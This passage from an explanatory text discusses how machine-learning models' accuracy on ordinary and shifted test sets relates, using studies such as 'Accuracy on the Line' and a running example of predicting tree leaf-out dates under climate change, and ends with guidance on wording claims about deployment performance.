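Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets. In many image datasets, models that did better on the ordinary test set also did better on the shifted one. Where this pattern holds, a developer could use random-split scores to choose between models without running a shifted test.

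The points lie closest to a straight line after a probit transformation, which turns an accuracy into the number of standard deviations below which that share of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the line is

Shifted probit = 0.8 × ordinary probit − 0.3

A model with 84.1% ordinary accuracy then has a shifted probit of 0.5, which corresponds to 69.1% accuracy, and one with 97.7% has a shifted probit of 1.3, which corresponds to 90.3%. Every model loses accuracy, but the ranking stays the same.

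Across 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002–2013 and tested on images from 2016–2018, the line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy on the later images had an R² of 0.984. For new test sets that imitated CIFAR-10, the R² was at least 0.995. Changing the settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line but not away from it. The pattern did not hold for tumour detection at a new hospital, where models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50% to 95%.

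Even a line that fits well has limited use before deployment, because fitting it requires labels from the new conditions. For leaf-out dates in 2080, those labels do not exist yet. Without them, a developer who trusts the pattern can rank models but cannot tell how accurate the best one will be.

#### The Swiss models do not follow a line

Across the seven fitted models in the earlier table of spring results, the correlation between R² on random site-years and R² on the latest decade is −0.18. Seven models are too few to establish a negative trend, but the result doesn't support choosing a model by its R² on the random split.

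Adding the null model raises the correlation to 0.90 because that model scores far below the others on both tests. The correlation can therefore be strong across a wide range of models even if ordinary accuracy is useless for choosing among the good ones. Miller and colleagues' testbed also covers a wide range, including models trained on as little as 1% of the data, but their linear fits are often tight enough to be informative within a narrower range too.

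In WhyShift, the line relating source and target performance fits best in the two settings where changed inputs account for most of the drop. Liu and colleagues conclude that a change in the relation between inputs and outcome weakens the fit. But the other five settings don't follow a simple rule. A changed relation accounts for a larger share of the drop in the taxi data than in any other setting, yet the line fits better there than in the accident data, where that share is only 60%.

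#### How the line can slope the wrong way

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe conditions in which higher accuracy on ordinary test data goes with lower accuracy on shifted data. They show that label errors combined with nuisance features (inputs with no real bearing on the target) can be enough to cause this, and they prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under such conditions.

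A model of leaf-out could meet both conditions. If a volunteer recorded a leaf-out date a week late, a flexible model might fit the mistake by giving weight to December rainfall. That weight might do little harm while December rainfall keeps its usual distribution, but more harm once the distribution changes.

#### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a benchmark cannot test whether models avoid spurious correlations if in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy have a strong positive correlation across models. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with chest X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs contain a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube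 would miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

If patients at a second hospital also have tubes, the shortcut works there too, and accuracy on the ordinary and shifted tests rises together. The shifted test is informative only if the shortcut stops working. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new conditions or become weak enough relative to the noise.

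Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, the positive correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data disappears. They find that most leading benchmarks still have this correlation, which is a good reason not to use them as evidence that a model avoids spurious features. These benchmarks can still suit other purposes, since spurious features remain predictive after the shift in some real deployments. A developer should prefer a test that imitates the intended use, whether or not it produces the correlation.

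An average can also hide a group of records for which the line slopes downwards. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for such groups:

| Shifted test set | Models | Correlation, all images | Correlation, selected images | Images selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 1,800 | 0.86 | −0.60 | 55,000 (77%) |
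| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 2,980 | 0.89 | −0.77 | up to 1,000 (16%) |

The images were chosen to make the correlation as low as possible, so a negative value is less surprising. But the models used to select the images were separate from those used in the final test, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Random selections kept a strong positive correlation, and selecting the images that models most often got wrong gave only a weak one. The size of the group with a clear negative correlation varies between datasets, and in one dataset of sketches it was only about 6% of the images.

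For chest X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. A hospital with the same mix of patients as the test data would still gain on average from the more accurate model. It would gain less, or get worse results, if it treated many more patients with these conditions.

### From one past shift to a future one

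Each of the three parts of a drop recurs in deployment under different circumstances. In the invented example, the model's average error over a future decade with 10% ordinary, 30% mild and 60% warm springs would be 0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.6 × 12 = 10.7 days. This assumes that the error for each type of spring stays the same and that the new warm springs are no warmer than those in the test.

Refitting the model on all years up to 2022 adds the warm springs of the test decade to its training data, so part of the measured drop should disappear. The drop is therefore a better description of training on data up to 2002 and predicting ten years later than of the refitted model that people will use.

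#### A larger shift

One test cannot show how error grows with warming. If 1 °C adds half a day to the error, 3 °C would add 1.5 days under linear growth but 4.5 days under quadratic growth. The downscaling network's error, for example, grew faster in the later periods. A threshold could make the rise even steeper, as might happen if winters became too mild for the buds. Testing at several temperatures within the record can reveal curvature, but not a threshold outside the record's range.

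The shift in the test split must also be in the same direction as the shift expected in deployment, so the high-site elevation split can't be used to estimate how much warming will increase the error, however large its shift.

#### New combinations

A future spring can combine familiar conditions in an unfamiliar way. Suppose leaves open on these days of the year:

| | Cool spring | Warm spring |
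|---|---|---|
| Cold winter | 120 | 108 |
| Mild winter | 118 | 112 |

If the training data lack mild winters followed by warm springs, a model can learn that a warm spring brings leaf-out forward by 12 days and a mild winter by 2. It then adds the two effects and predicts day 106 when both occur, which is six days too early, although its predictions for the other three combinations are right. A developer can test for this by training on years with at most one warm season and holding out years with two. The Swiss record may contain only a few years to hold out, so the result would be uncertain.

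#### Changes absent from the record

No split of existing data can test how a model handles a change that the data do not contain. For example, foresters might replace the observed trees with southern varieties, MeteoSwiss might replace volunteers with webcams, or a new pest might change when leaves appear.

Past disruptions may give some idea of how a model would perform in future ones. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building benchmarks. For leaf-out, a developer could compare a model's errors before and after a station changed its observer. This would help estimate the effect of later changes of observer, but not of a new pest.

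There is some evidence that results from one shift carry over to another. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues, for example, found that networks' errors on seasonal shifts were linked to their errors on climate shifts. This supports using a past shift to rank models more than to forecast the size of their errors.

### When the backtest meets real use

Developers call a test that imitates past use, such as a chronological split, a backtest. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) compares such a test with real use for a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. The researchers ran the model prospectively, on patients as they came in, and defined

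Performance gap = prospective performance − retrospective performance

They then attributed part of the gap to temporal shift and the rest to infrastructure shift. Temporal shift covers changes in patients and care over time, while infrastructure shift comes from differences between the data in a research database and the data the model receives in daily use. For instance, if staff entered a test result hours late, the research database would contain it, but the model would have had to predict without it.

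To separate the two causes, a developer can save the live inputs and later extract the same patients' data from the research database. The patients and dates are then identical, so any difference in performance comes from differences between the live inputs and the extracted data. A chronological split normally takes training and test records from the same database, so it cannot detect this problem.

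Climate projections introduce their own infrastructure shift, because their weather comes from a simulation rather than the observation-based grid. Running the model on simulated weather for 2013–2022 would be a useful check. Such simulations do not usually reproduce the weather of particular years, so the developer would have to compare the average and spread of the predicted dates with those of the observed dates, rather than score each spring.

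### What a developer can claim

A claim about deployment should specify the conditions, group of records and model version it covers. The developer should compare the expected inputs, and their combinations, with those in the tests, and report errors separately for groups that matter to users. Stanford HAI warns that averages across datasets can hide important variation, and that selecting models using evaluations unlike the intended use may reinforce spurious correlations.

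The wording below uses PhenoFormer's scores where they exist and N where a developer would insert a result.

| Evidence | Check first | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Do near-duplicates appear in both sets? | "The RMSE was 8.5 days on other records from the same sites and period." |
| One chronological split | How many separate years does the test contain, and were they easier to predict? | "A version trained on 1951–2002 had an RMSE of 9.0 days in 2013–2022." |
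| Several warm test sets | Do they agree, and does the error rise with temperature? | "The RMSE rose by N days in the warmest years on record." |
| Warm test sets that cover the expected inputs | Are the combinations of conditions covered, and is a changed relation likely? | "We expect an RMSE near N days next decade if trees respond to weather as they did in the test years." |
| Prospective use | Did the developer fix the model beforehand and use the live data? | "The RMSE was N days in use from 2023 to 2026." |
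| Projection beyond the warmest years on record | Do models with different mechanisms agree, and do experiments support them? | "This projection depends on the model's assumptions about warmer springs. Its accuracy is unknown." |
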